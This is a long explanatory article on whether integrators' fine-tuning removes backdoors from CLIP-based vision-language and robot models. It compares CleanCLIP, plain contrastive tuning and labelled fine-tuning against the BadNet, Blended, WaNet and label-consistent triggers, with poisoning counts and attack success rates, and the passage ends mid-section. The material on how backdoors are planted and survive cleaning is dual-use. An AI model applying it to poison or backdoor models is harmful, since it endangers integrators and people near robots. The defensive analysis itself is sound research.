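# Whether fine-tuning removes backdoors from vision-language models

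## Backdoors, supplied models and what an integrator trains

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be an image patch, an object in the scene or a phrase. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early example in *BadNets*. Their street-sign classifier recognises signs about as well as one without a backdoor, but it classifies a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign.

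Backdoors are a worry mainly for companies that download or buy a model instead of training one. Such a company, the integrator, usually fine-tunes the model, which means training the supplied weights (the numbers set by earlier training) further on a smaller dataset of its own. The integrator does this to fit the model to a product and may give no thought to backdoors, but fine-tuning can affect a backdoor too, because a backdoor is only a particular setting of the weights. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes a prevailing view among researchers that fine-tuning on clean data, meaning data without triggers, weakens or even erases a backdoor. How far that is true depends a good deal on which weights the training changes, and so on how the model is built.

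### How a vision-language model reads an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, a model with two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The training data were 400 million images with their captions, collected from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N image–caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption. That gives an N × N table in which only N entries belong to real pairs. The training objective, a contrastive loss, pushes those N similarities up and the other N² − N down. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write it as follows, with I and T for the image and caption vectors, scaled to length one:

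$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

The first sum treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the N captions as possible answers. The second does the same for each caption, with the images as answers. The temperature τ, which the model learns along with its weights, sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss. Suppose a batch has two pairs, τ is 0.07 (the value at which Radford and colleagues start), and an image has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other. The fraction in the first sum is then about 0.95, so further training on that image can reduce the loss only slightly.

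The encoders learn whatever helps match an image with its caption, because nothing in the formula refers to what the picture shows. If a certain sticker always appears with the word "banana", the sticker is as useful for matching as the fruit.

A trained CLIP model can classify images without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", encodes the captions, and assigns the image to the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image vector. Alternatively, the user can discard the text encoder and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the image vectors.

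Models that answer questions about a picture combine an image encoder with a language model. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists CLIP among the most popular image encoders for such models. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A small network called the projector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes patches and words together. *OpenVLA* (2024) extends the design to robots. Its vision-language-action (VLA) model has image encoders with 600 million parameters, a two-layer projector and the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. It divides each dimension of the robot's movement into 256 intervals and assigns each interval a token in the language model's vocabulary, so the model outputs movements the same way it outputs text.

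### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

A backdoored classifier is judged on its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and its attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker intended. Bansal and colleagues leave images from the attacker's target class out of the ASR, since a correct answer on those would look like a successful attack. One CLIP model that they trained on poisoned data had an ASR of 99.94% and a clean accuracy of 19.06%. The clean accuracy is low only because they trained on 3 million pairs, and the backdoor did not visibly reduce it. ASRs from different papers are not always comparable, because some attackers want any wrong answer and studies of robots use another formula.

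In CLIP, the backdoor changes the image encoder's vectors as well as the final choice of class. Bansal and colleagues took 500 images, added a trigger to a copy of each, and measured the distance between the encoder's vectors for the two versions. The average distance corresponded to a cosine similarity of 0.8 in a clean model and about 0.19 in the poisoned model, where the triggered images also formed their own cluster. A classifier, projector or robot policy that takes its input from the poisoned encoder therefore receives a vector that contains little information about the real object when the trigger is present.

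### Poisoned data and altered weights

A backdoor can enter through the training data even when the supplier is honest. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, pasted a small checkerboard patch onto a few hundred images and gave them captions that mentioned the target class. They varied the captions because the text encoder could have absorbed the false match with a single caption by moving that caption's vector. Varied captions make it simpler for training to change the image encoder, where the attacker wants the backdoor. Poisoning 300 of 3 million pairs gave an ASR of about 50% in zero-shot classification. Bansal and colleagues reached 95% with 75 pairs, but they trained for 64 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 30 for Carlini and Terzis.

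An integrator would struggle to rule this out by inspecting the data. OpenVLA's own robot data are public, but the developers of its encoders and language model released weights without details of the training data. Even full access might not be enough, because checking examples one at a time can miss the danger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that failed to produce a backdoor alone but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format.

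A backdoor can also come from a supplier, or someone posing as one, who alters the finished weights. Gu and colleagues allow this attacker to poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand, as long as the model keeps the agreed architecture and passes the customer's accuracy test. Bansal and colleagues downloaded the public CLIP model and fine-tuned it on 500,000 pairs, only 1,500 of which were poisoned. The attack success rate reached 94.6%, while clean accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. Anyone could upload such a model under a plausible name.

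The integrator sees a working model whether the attacker poisoned the training data or supplied the model. Someone who slips images into a web-scale dataset has no control over what happens afterwards, but a malicious supplier holds the finished model and can simulate the customer's fine-tuning before release. Li and colleagues designed an attack around such a simulation.

### A robot arm in a warehouse

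A hypothetical integrator installs robot arms in warehouses. It fine-tunes a supplied vision-language model on pictures of its customers' aisles and uses it to name the objects that the arm must avoid. A separate program, the safety filter, receives these names and corrects any movement that would hit a named object. Someone then leaves a pallet jack within the arm's reach, and a printed label on it happens to be the backdoor's trigger. The model identifies the pallet jack as a floor marking. Floor markings are not obstacles, so the filter receives no constraint for the pallet jack and does not stop the arm from hitting it. No component logs a fault, because the model returned a valid name and the filter enforced every constraint it had.

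Real systems are built this way. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask a vision-language model to name the most critical obstacle in view. A detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras locate it in space, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid. At each step, the filter picks the movement closest to the one the robot's policy proposed that keeps the gripper clear of the ellipsoid. In simulation, this raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9% when the arm could move its gripper but not rotate it. Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, provided the safety assessment is accurate. They list misidentified obstacles among the causes of the remaining collisions. No attacker was involved in these errors, but a backdoor would let an attacker choose when the model misidentifies an obstacle.

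Other designs depend on names in a similar way. *From Words to Safety* (2025) turns spoken-style instructions into constraints, then locates the objects they mention. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes constraints such as "avoid the milk box".

### Which weights move

"Fine-tuning" covers several procedures, and they reach different parts of the supplied model.

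| What the integrator trains | Weights that move | Weights that stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Image encoder, projector, language model and output layer | None |
| LoRA adapters | Small added matrices beside selected layers | All the original weights |
| The projector or the action head | The connecting network, or the part that produces movements | Usually the image encoder and the language model |
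| A new output layer | The new layer | Everything the supplier delivered |
| A policy, by reinforcement learning | Any of the above, as the integrator chooses | The rest |

Cost leads integrators to avoid the top row. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports choosing LoRA for work with a real UR5 arm because full training of OpenVLA can need up to eight A100 processors. LoRA keeps a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W with a scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, that means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Across OpenVLA, LoRA trains 1.4% of the parameters. The layer's behaviour changes because the model computes with the sum, but the supplied weights are all still in the file. An engineer who removes the adapter restores the supplied model, including any backdoor it contained.

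A report that a model was fine-tuned with LoRA does not show whether its image encoder changed. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026), a study of robotic endoscopy, places OpenVLA's adapters in the vision layers, the projector and the language model, but freezes the visual modules of two other robot models, π0 and π0.5. NVIDIA's *Isaac GR00T N1.6 Fine-Tuning* describes a default recipe that mainly trains the robot model's action head and projector, with the option to update the vision or language backbone. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trains only the projector. However, there can be a reason to adapt the vision-language part. In the simulated tasks of *VLAFlow* (2026), adapters there came close to matching full fine-tuning, while adapters in the action part alone struggled to match it.

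Training a new output layer on a frozen encoder doesn't change how the encoder responds to the trigger. The attack may still fail, because the new layer may not map the resulting embedding to the answer the attacker wanted. Carlini and Terzis found cases in which the zero-shot classifier was vulnerable but a linear probe on the same encoder was not, and they had no explanation for this.

Reinforcement learning changes the source of the training signal. The robot tries movements, and training favours those that earn a high reward. Which weights to update is a separate decision. *EndoVLA-OOV* applies reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of the desired output) and keeps a frozen copy of the earlier policy as a reference.

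### Why clean data may leave the backdoor alone

The warehouse integrator's training pictures never show the trigger, so the training loss doesn't penalise the model for mistaking a pallet jack that carries the trigger for a floor marking. If the backdoor fades, it does so as a side effect of other changes to the model.

The effect of fine-tuning on a backdoor depends, to first order, on the angle between two gradients. Let L be the loss on clean data and let B measure how badly the backdoor works, so that a low B means a reliable attack. One training step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L, which changes B by approximately −η⟨∇B, ∇L⟩. If the gradients are orthogonal, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged to first order. If their inner product is negative, B rises and the backdoor weakens, and if it is positive, B falls and the backdoor gets stronger. *Provable one-poison backdoor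 attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identified orthogonality between these gradients as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, gave an early argument, based on individual neurons, for why fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor. They found neurons that stayed silent on clean inputs and fired on triggered ones. Gradient descent does not update a neuron that no training input activates, so clean fine-tuning should leave these neurons unchanged. Their results only partly fit this argument. Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 92% on traffic signs and from 77% to 43.5% on spoken digits, but from 100% to zero on faces, even though the face network was the one in which they showed clearly separate backdoor neurons. They also built an attack that forces the backdoor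 onto neurons that clean inputs use, which should make fine-tuning more effective. It was more effective on traffic signs, where the success rate fell from 90% to 42%, but not on spoken digits, where it fell from 78% to 52%.

The size of the weight changes matters as well as their direction. A backdoored model already does well on clean data, as *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) points out, so ordinary fine-tuning has little to correct and barely moves the weights. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes a similar hypothesis that fine-tuning cannot leave the local minimum where it starts. This probably partly explains why Bansal and colleagues still measured an attack success rate of 99.8% after fine-tuning CLIP on clean pairs with its original loss.

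An integrator who fine-tunes for a new task is somewhat more likely to remove a backdoor, because the model starts out worse at the task and fine-tuning has to change the weights more. But the backdoor can still survive. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifier of American signs to recognise Swedish ones, and the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Liu and colleagues observe that enough random noise in the weights would destroy any backdoor, since in the limit it amounts to training from scratch. But an integrator uses a supplied model to keep most of what the model has learned. NVIDIA's *Isaac GR00T* course material gives preserving general capabilities as an aim of fine-tuning, and settings that preserve those may also preserve a backdoor.

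## The CleanCLIP experiments

Bansal and colleagues measured the 99.8% attack success rate after clean fine-tuning in a control experiment while testing CleanCLIP. CleanCLIP is a cleansing method, meaning training or editing intended to remove a backdoor from a finished model without lowering its clean accuracy. Bansal and colleagues knew of no earlier defence for models trained on image–caption pairs. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) compared the existing defences and found that only CleanCLIP could clean a model after training. The others all changed the original training, which is finished by the time an integrator receives the model.

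### One training step

CleanCLIP fine-tunes the supplied model on clean image–caption pairs. It keeps CLIP's contrastive loss and adds a self-supervised loss, which compares each image with an altered copy of itself, and each caption with an altered copy of itself. With a tilde for an altered copy, and the other symbols as in the CLIP loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde{I}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde{I}_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde{T}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde{T}_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

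The full CleanCLIP loss is λ₁ times the CLIP loss plus λ₂ times this self-supervised loss. Bansal and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 1 in their main experiments.

In their slides, Bansal and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a batch of two image-caption pairs, captioned "A dog wearing sunglasses" and "A cat against a black background". The software first makes an altered copy of each image and caption. AutoAugment, a standard collection of image changes such as rotation, shearing and colour shifts, alters the images. EDA, which replaces, inserts, swaps or deletes words, alters the captions, changing "sunglasses" to "shades" and "cat" to "kitten". The image encoder then computes a vector for each of the four images, and the text encoder computes one for each of the four captions.

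The software uses these eight vectors to fill three 2 × 2 tables of similarities. The first compares images with captions, as in ordinary CLIP training, the second images with altered images, and the third captions with altered captions. Each diagonal entry is the similarity of a matching pair, and the loss falls when these entries rise relative to the others.

Suppose the dog picture has a similarity of 0.55 with its own altered copy and 0.50 with the altered cat, and τ is 0.07. The fraction for the dog picture is then about 0.67, and it adds the negative logarithm of that fraction, 0.40, to the loss. The picture in the earlier example of the CLIP loss, with a fraction of about 0.95, adds only 0.06. These numbers are invented, but the contrast is plausible because a standard CLIP model has trained on the image–caption table for many epochs and never on the other two, so it has more left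 to learn from the new loss. The software adds up the weighted losses, computes the gradient and updates both encoders. Bansal and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, so each of their tables was 64 × 64.

### Why training each modality separately might help

The backdoor in a poisoned CLIP model links the two modalities, so that a patch in the image predicts the word "banana" in the caption. This link is probably easy to learn. Bansal and colleagues tracked the similarity of matching image-caption pairs during pre-training and found that it rose much faster for poisoned pairs than for clean ones.

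CleanCLIP argues that a loss computed only on images gives the encoder no reason to use the trigger patch to predict a caption, because the loss involves no captions. To do well on this loss, the encoder must produce a vector that describes an image fully enough to distinguish it from 63 others, even after a change of colour or angle. In a poisoned model, the vector of a triggered image encodes little besides the trigger, so it would be poor at distinguishing that image from the others.

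This argument is incomplete because the clean data contain no triggers, so the self-supervised loss does not directly penalise the backdoor either. Any effect on triggered images must come from generalisation. Perhaps an encoder that learns to give a picture and its sheared copy nearly the same vector also learns to discount other superficial changes, including triggers. That would fit the finding that a trigger which warps the image was the easiest to remove. Or an unfamiliar loss may simply move the weights further. Bansal and colleagues did not set out to separate these explanations, but the controls provide some evidence.

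### Four attacks and two controls

For each attack, Bansal and colleagues poisoned 1,500 (0.05%) of the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a public collection of web images with captions. They used "banana" as the target and assumed the rest of the pairs were clean. They trained a CLIP model from scratch on this data, with a ResNet-50 (a common convolutional network) as its image encoder, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs from the same collection.

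The BadNet attack pastes a 16 × 16 patch of random noise somewhere in the image. The Blended attack mixes the whole image with noise in a ratio of 80 to 20, and the WaNet attack warps the image slightly. All three replace the caption with one about a banana. The label-consistent attack puts a patch only on images whose captions already mention bananas and leaves the captions unchanged, so a person checking the pairs would find no mismatch.

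The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, with clean accuracy on ImageNet (a standard test with 1,000 classes) in brackets.

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | Contrastive loss only | Self-supervised loss only | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.94 (19.06) | 99.8 (18.49) | 0.9 (13.05) | 10.46 (18.10) |
| Blended | 99.45 (18.33) | 99.0 (17.83) | 0.5 (11.09) | 9.8 (18.14) |
| WaNet | 99.17 (18.83) | 98.0 (17.87) | 0.02 (12.79) | 0.1 (18.69) |
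| Label-consistent | 83.58 (19.33) | 70.12 (18.43) | 0.9 (13.43) | 11.08 (18.99) |

The contrastive-only column is the closest to what an integrator does when it continues CLIP's training on captioned images without trying to remove backdoors. BadNet lost 0.14 percentage points over ten epochs of clean data. Only the label-consistent attack, which started out weaker, declined noticeably. However, the clean pairs came from the same collection as the pre-training data, so they gave the model little new to learn. Pictures from a very different domain could change the weights more.

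The self-supervised loss alone cut every attack's success rate to below 1%, but the models lost about a third of their clean accuracy. Bansal and colleagues explain that nothing in this loss keeps images aligned with captions, so the model loses part of the alignment it learned in pre-training, including the false match between the trigger and "banana". In CleanCLIP, the contrastive term preserves the true matches while the self-supervised term weakens the false one. Clean accuracy under CleanCLIP stayed within one percentage point of its starting value in all four cases.

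A model with an ASR of 10% is still far from clean. It classifies about 5,200 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as bananas when they carry the patch, whereas the public CLIP model, which has no backdoor, did this with none of them. Verma and colleagues count a model as clean only if its ASR is 5% or below. A robot's camera would also capture a trigger in many frames, which gives an attacker more than one chance, although these chances would not be independent because consecutive frames are so similar.

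A control at one learning rate leaves open whether the contrastive loss failed because the training was too gentle. Verma and colleagues repeated both controls on their own poisoned models, using 100,000 clean pairs, 20 epochs and as many as 14 learning rates. Either loss alone reduced the ASR only at a significant cost in accuracy. So plain contrastive fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor if the training is aggressive enough, but it damages the model along the way. With both losses together, they found versions at or below 5% that had lost nothing: accuracy went from 16.0% to 16.5% for a model trained on 3 million pairs, and from 23.8% to 24.0% for one trained on 6 million. This is fairly good evidence that CleanCLIP does more than move the weights a long way. (The same work found CleanCLIP much less effective on models whose pre-training had already included a self-supervised loss.)

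Verma and colleagues chose those versions by measuring the ASR after every epoch. An integrator who does not know the trigger cannot do this, but that may not matter much for models pre-trained with the contrastive loss alone. Verma and colleagues plotted three cleaning runs for such models at different learning rates, and all three ended with high accuracy and a low ASR, so an integrator could have trained to the end and kept the last version.

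The self-supervised loss also needs clean data to work. When Bansal and colleagues added it to pre-training, with the poisoned pairs still in the dataset, the resulting models had an ASR of 90.7% for BadNet, 99.2% for Blended and 88.4% for WaNet. Only the label-consistent attack failed. The researchers also tried to find the poisoned pairs during pre-training and unlearn them. A clean CLIP model flagged 65% of the BadNet pairs as mismatched, but the roughly 530 it missed were enough to keep the ASR at 99.9%. It flagged only 3 of the 1,500 label-consistent pairs, as expected, since their captions match their images.

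### What happens to the image vectors

The attack success rate records only which class wins. The distances that Bansal and colleagues measured between images and their triggered copies, with the Blended trigger, give a fuller picture. They define the distance as

$$d = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the vector of an image and the vector of its triggered copy. For vectors of length one, this is the squared straight-line distance, because ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2⟨a, b⟩ and the first two terms are both 1. Rearranging gives cos θ = 1 − d/2. A distance of 1.62 is therefore a cosine of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and a distance of 0.57 is a cosine of about 0.72.

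| Model | Average d | Cosine | Angle with that cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 0.40 | 0.80 | 37° |
| Poisoned | 1.62 | 0.19 | 79° |
| Poisoned, then contrastive fine-tuning | 1.58 | 0.21 | 78° |
| Poisoned, then CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.72 | 44° |

The Blended trigger moves the vector by 37° even in the clean model, because it changes every pixel. Taking 0.40 as the normal distance, contrastive fine-tuning covered about 3% of the way back from 1.62 and CleanCLIP about 86%. The figure for contrastive fine-tuning, which appears in the slides by Bansal and colleagues, rules out the possibility that this control substantially weakened the backdoor while the ASR stayed near 100%. That can happen because the target class only needs to score higher than the other 999 classes.

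In the poisoned model, real pictures of bananas lay at a distance of 1.5 from the triggered images, a cosine similarity of only 0.25. The backdoor had therefore given triggered images their own region of the image encoder's vector space, one that matches the banana caption, rather than making them resemble real banana pictures. After cleaning, the distance between real banana pictures and triggered images was 0.5, slightly less than the 0.57 between triggered images and their own clean copies. That could be a remnant of the backdoor, or CleanCLIP could have drawn all images closer together. Bansal and colleagues do not give the distance between unrelated clean images, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

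A backdoor in the image vectors can affect even an integrator who trains a linear probe and never uses captions again. Bansal and colleagues trained a probe on the BadNet-poisoned encoder with clean ImageNet labels, and its ASR was 89.8%. On the encoder treated with CleanCLIP, the ASR was 3.7%, and clean accuracy remained at 40%. The poisoned encoder was evidently not one of those on which Carlini and Terzis found a probe to be safe, and training the probe on clean labels did little to help.

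### The public CLIP model

Because a model with 19% accuracy is of little use in a product, Bansal and colleagues repeated the test on the public CLIP model, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They had backdoored it by fine-tuning. With 250,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP lowered the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17% and clean accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. It worked less well here than on the small models, despite having two and a half times as much clean data.

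They report no contrastive-only control for this model, so one cannot tell from their figures how much of the fall came from the self-supervised loss. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide such a control in *GARD*, a paper on a newer cleansing method. They backdoored the public CLIP model in several ways, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs with either the contrastive loss alone or CleanCLIP. One round of tests used 500,000 clean pairs from CC3M. Another used 20,000 ImageNet images, each captioned "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The table shows the ASR in per cent for a version of CLIP with a vision transformer as its image encoder.

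| Attack | Before | Contrastive, 500,000 pairs | CleanCLIP, 500,000 pairs | Contrastive, 20,000 images | CleanCLIP, 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.92 | 44.09 | 31.46 | 99.73 | 99.79 |
| Blended | 99.86 | 75.71 | 0.12 | 90.11 | 33.40 |
| SIG (a wave pattern over the image) | 99.55 | 22.81 | 7.96 | 93.22 | 90.95 |
| BadEncoder (a white patch) | 99.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 5.01 | 1.01 |

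Plain contrastive fine-tuning with 500,000 pairs more than halved the ASR for BadNet and removed BadEncoder almost completely. On a version with a ResNet-50 encoder, it lowered the ASR for BadNet to 35.6%, compared with 21.9% for CleanCLIP, and the ASR for Blended to 0.2%. The self-supervised loss still helped in most of these cases, but its advantage for BadNet was about 13 points, whereas Bansal and colleagues had found an advantage of almost 90.

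The most important of the many differences between the two studies is probably how much training went into the backdoor compared with the cleaning. Bansal and colleagues trained the backdoor into their small model over 64 epochs on 3 million pairs, or about 1.5 million steps, then fine-tuned it for about 16,000 steps at a learning rate 50 times lower. Wang and colleagues trained the BadNet backdoor for about 39,000 steps, then fine-tuned for about 78,000 at a learning rate 4.5 times higher. A backdoor that a supplier adds by lightly modifying a good model may be easier to disturb than one present since pre-training. The number of steps could also help explain why neither method made any real difference to BadNet in the round with 20,000 images, where ten epochs came to only about 3,100 steps.

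Most integrators have a dataset closer to 20,000 images than to 500,000 captioned pairs, so the last two columns are more realistic for them. Heavier fine-tuning also reduced clean accuracy. With 500,000 pairs, the BadNet model's clean accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.4% under the contrastive loss and to 54.9% under CleanCLIP.

The results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues also tested image–text retrieval, in which the model finds the caption that belongs to an image. Contrastive fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs reduced BadNet's success rate from 53.4% to 1.8% in retrieval, but left it at 44% in classification. An integrator who tests only one use of a model can easily misjudge how vulnerable it is in another.

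### Loss weight, number of poisons and clean data

Bansal and colleagues varied the conditions of the small-model experiment one at a time. Raising the weight of the self-supervised loss, λ₂, from 0.5 to 8 lowered the ASR of the Blended attack at every step and left clean accuracy largely unchanged. For BadNet, the ASR was 10.5% at a weight of 1 and 7.7% at a weight of 8. An integrator who uses CleanCLIP therefore has some reason to choose a high weight, even without knowing the trigger.

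Increasing the number of poisoned pairs made CleanCLIP only slightly less effective. With the weight λ₂ at 8, it left an ASR of 2.4% after 75 poisoned pairs, 3.7% after 300 and 7.7% after 1,500, while the untreated models were all above 95%. The share of poisoned pairs in the pre-training set also appears to matter. With 1,500 in a set of only 500,000, the remaining ASR was 24.7%, and a higher weight reduced it to 14%. The paper gives conflicting values for the weight used in this comparison, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact numbers.

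The effect of the clean data was more erratic. The next table shows the ASR in per cent after CleanCLIP with different amounts of CC3M data and with 100,000 pairs from two other collections of captioned photographs, MSCOCO and SBU Captions.

| Attack | CC3M, 10,000 | CC3M, 50,000 | CC3M, 100,000 | MSCOCO, 100,000 | SBU, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 53.00 | 50.32 | 10.46 | 29.31 | 2.5 |
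| Blended | 5.9 | 1.74 | 7.2 | 0 | 19.74 |
| WaNet | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 3.79 | 5.4 |
| Label-consistent | 27.52 | 20.28 | 11.08 | 5.96 | 0.04 |
| Average clean accuracy | 18.45 | 18.57 | 18.45 | 15.09 | 15.11 |

Removing the patch attacks took the most data. BadNet's success rate barely changed between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs, then fell from 50% to 10% at 100,000. For WaNet, 10,000 pairs were enough. Bansal and colleagues remark that the triggers people notice most easily are the hardest to remove. This is a problem for robotics, where an attacker would more likely stick a printed label on an object than warp the camera's image. If every run lasted the default ten epochs, though, the smaller datasets also meant fewer training steps, and an integrator with 10,000 pairs might do better by training for longer. The experiment does not show whether that works.

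Small differences in the table mean little, because the paper reports 7.2% for Blended with 100,000 pairs in this comparison and 9.8% in its main one, apparently for the same settings.

The differences between MSCOCO and SBU are too large to dismiss in this way. SBU nearly removed the BadNet backdoor, while MSCOCO left 29%. For Blended, MSCOCO removed the backdoor and SBU left 20%. An integrator who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't tell which dataset to use. Combining the two might be sensible, but Bansal and colleagues did not try it, and they don't explain the pattern.

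Clean accuracy dropped by almost four percentage points with both outside collections, a fifth of the models' original accuracy. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the difference between these images and the pre-training data. The learning rate, which was 50 times higher than in the CC3M runs, may have contributed just as much. Bansal and colleagues also searched for settings and reported the best results, and an integrator could not repeat that search without a way to measure the ASR.

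### What CleanCLIP requires of an integrator

CleanCLIP needs a caption for each image. The warehouse company may have a large archive of aisle photographs, but without captions it cannot compute the contrastive term, and using the self-supervised term alone lowers accuracy too much. Short automatic captions would only partly solve the problem, because different pictures can get the same caption. If five pictures in a batch of 64 are captioned "a pallet jack", the contrastive loss treats each picture as a mismatch for the other four captions and pushes its vector away from theirs, even though those captions describe it correctly.

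The data must also be clean to a standard that is hard to guarantee. Verma and colleagues put 5 poisoned pairs among the 100,000 used for cleaning. The models that kept their accuracy then had an ASR of about 30–50%, where fully clean data had allowed 5% or less. A company that photographs its own aisles can probably rule out such pairs, unless the attacker's label is already on the equipment. A company that downloads a public caption collection to reach 100,000 pairs is relying on the kind of web data that may have carried the backdoor in the first place. (Bansal and colleagues had to assume that their own copy of CC3M was clean.)

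Finally, CleanCLIP needs both encoders, and suppliers often deliver only one. A vision-language model that answers questions, or a robot model such as OpenVLA, contains an image encoder but not the text encoder that was trained with it. The integrator could look for the original pair, clean it and put the image encoder back. But the projector and the language model were trained on the old encoder's vectors, so they would probably need further training. If the supplier changed the image encoder after pairing it with the language model, the original text encoder may no longer match it. Bansal and colleagues tested only complete CLIP models and classifiers built on their image encoders, so their results do not cover putting a cleaned encoder back into a larger model.

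Computing time is a smaller obstacle than obtaining captions. Wang and colleagues ran ten epochs of CleanCLIP on 500,000 pairs in about three and a half hours on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming. Bansal and colleagues also found that an integrator with class labels instead of captions could remove the same four backdoors by ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the image encoder.

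## Fine-tuning on the integrator's own labelled images

An integrator without captions may still have labelled images, because training a classifier requires them. Bansal and colleagues also fine-tuned their poisoned CLIP models on labelled images, and this removed the backdoors more completely than CleanCLIP had, although nothing in the procedure targets backdoors. They took 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, and trained the whole image encoder with a new classifier for ten epochs. They used cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which falls as the model gives the correct class a higher probability.

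The attack success rate fell to 0% for BadNet, Blended and WaNet, and to 0.17% for the label-consistent attack. That 0.17% is about 85 of the 50,000 validation images, and a model guessing at random would label about 50 of them as bananas. Clean accuracy rose from 19% to about 41%, but the model had never trained on ImageNet labels before fine-tuning.

The number of poisoned pairs hardly mattered. With 75, 300 or 1,500 poisoned pairs in the pre-training data, BadNet's success rate was at most 0.15% after labelled fine-tuning. With 1,500 poisoned pairs in a pre-training set of only 500,000, the success rate was 24.7% after CleanCLIP and 0.03% after labelled fine-tuning.

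### What removed the backdoor

Training a new classifier was not enough by itself to remove the backdoor. The linear probe also had a new classifier, trained on the frozen poisoned encoder, and its attack success rate was still 89.8%. The main difference is that fine-tuning also changed the encoder's weights. The fine-tuned model no longer has a working backdoor, but the two models have about the same clean accuracy, so an integrator who compared them on clean images would have no reason to prefer either.

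The weights could also move about five times as far as under CleanCLIP, even with half as many steps. The learning rate was 0.0001, ten times CleanCLIP's default, and with this optimiser the size of each update depends mostly on the learning rate. Bansal and colleagues attribute the result to forgetting, in which the encoder adapts to the new task and loses the association between trigger and target.

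The distance the weights moved is probably not the whole explanation. They also tried 5,000 labelled images, five per class, and the success rate was again 0% for all four attacks. If those runs also lasted ten epochs, they took fewer than 800 steps, and the weights could not have moved further than under CleanCLIP. But the resulting classifiers were too inaccurate for this to be much of a defence. Their average clean accuracy was 12.7%, lower than the same models had achieved without labels, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that the encoder had forgotten much of its pre-training. With 10,000 images the accuracy was 21.9%, so only the run with 50,000 produced a classifier that was clearly better than the supplied model.

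### How far the ImageNet result carries over

The poisoned models in this experiment were small and weak. Bansal and colleagues do not report labelled fine-tuning for the public CLIP model, which an integrator would be much more likely to use. When they applied CleanCLIP to that model, they used a learning rate of 0.000001, a hundredth of the rate in the labelled runs. An integrator with a strong encoder has the same reason to use a low rate, because a high one can destroy the abilities it chose the model for.

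The data were also unusually broad. Training on a thousand classes of animals, tools, vehicles and food can change many of the encoder's features, while training on a warehouse dataset with a dozen classes may leave most of them unchanged. ImageNet even contains the attacker's target class, so the fine-tuning data included 50 clean images of bananas with the correct label. The four triggers were standard ones, not designed to survive later training.

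Labelled fine-tuning also produces a classifier with a fixed list of answers, and the image encoder may no longer match the text encoder that came with it. The integrator would lose at least some of the ability to identify new objects by writing new captions.

### The distance that remained

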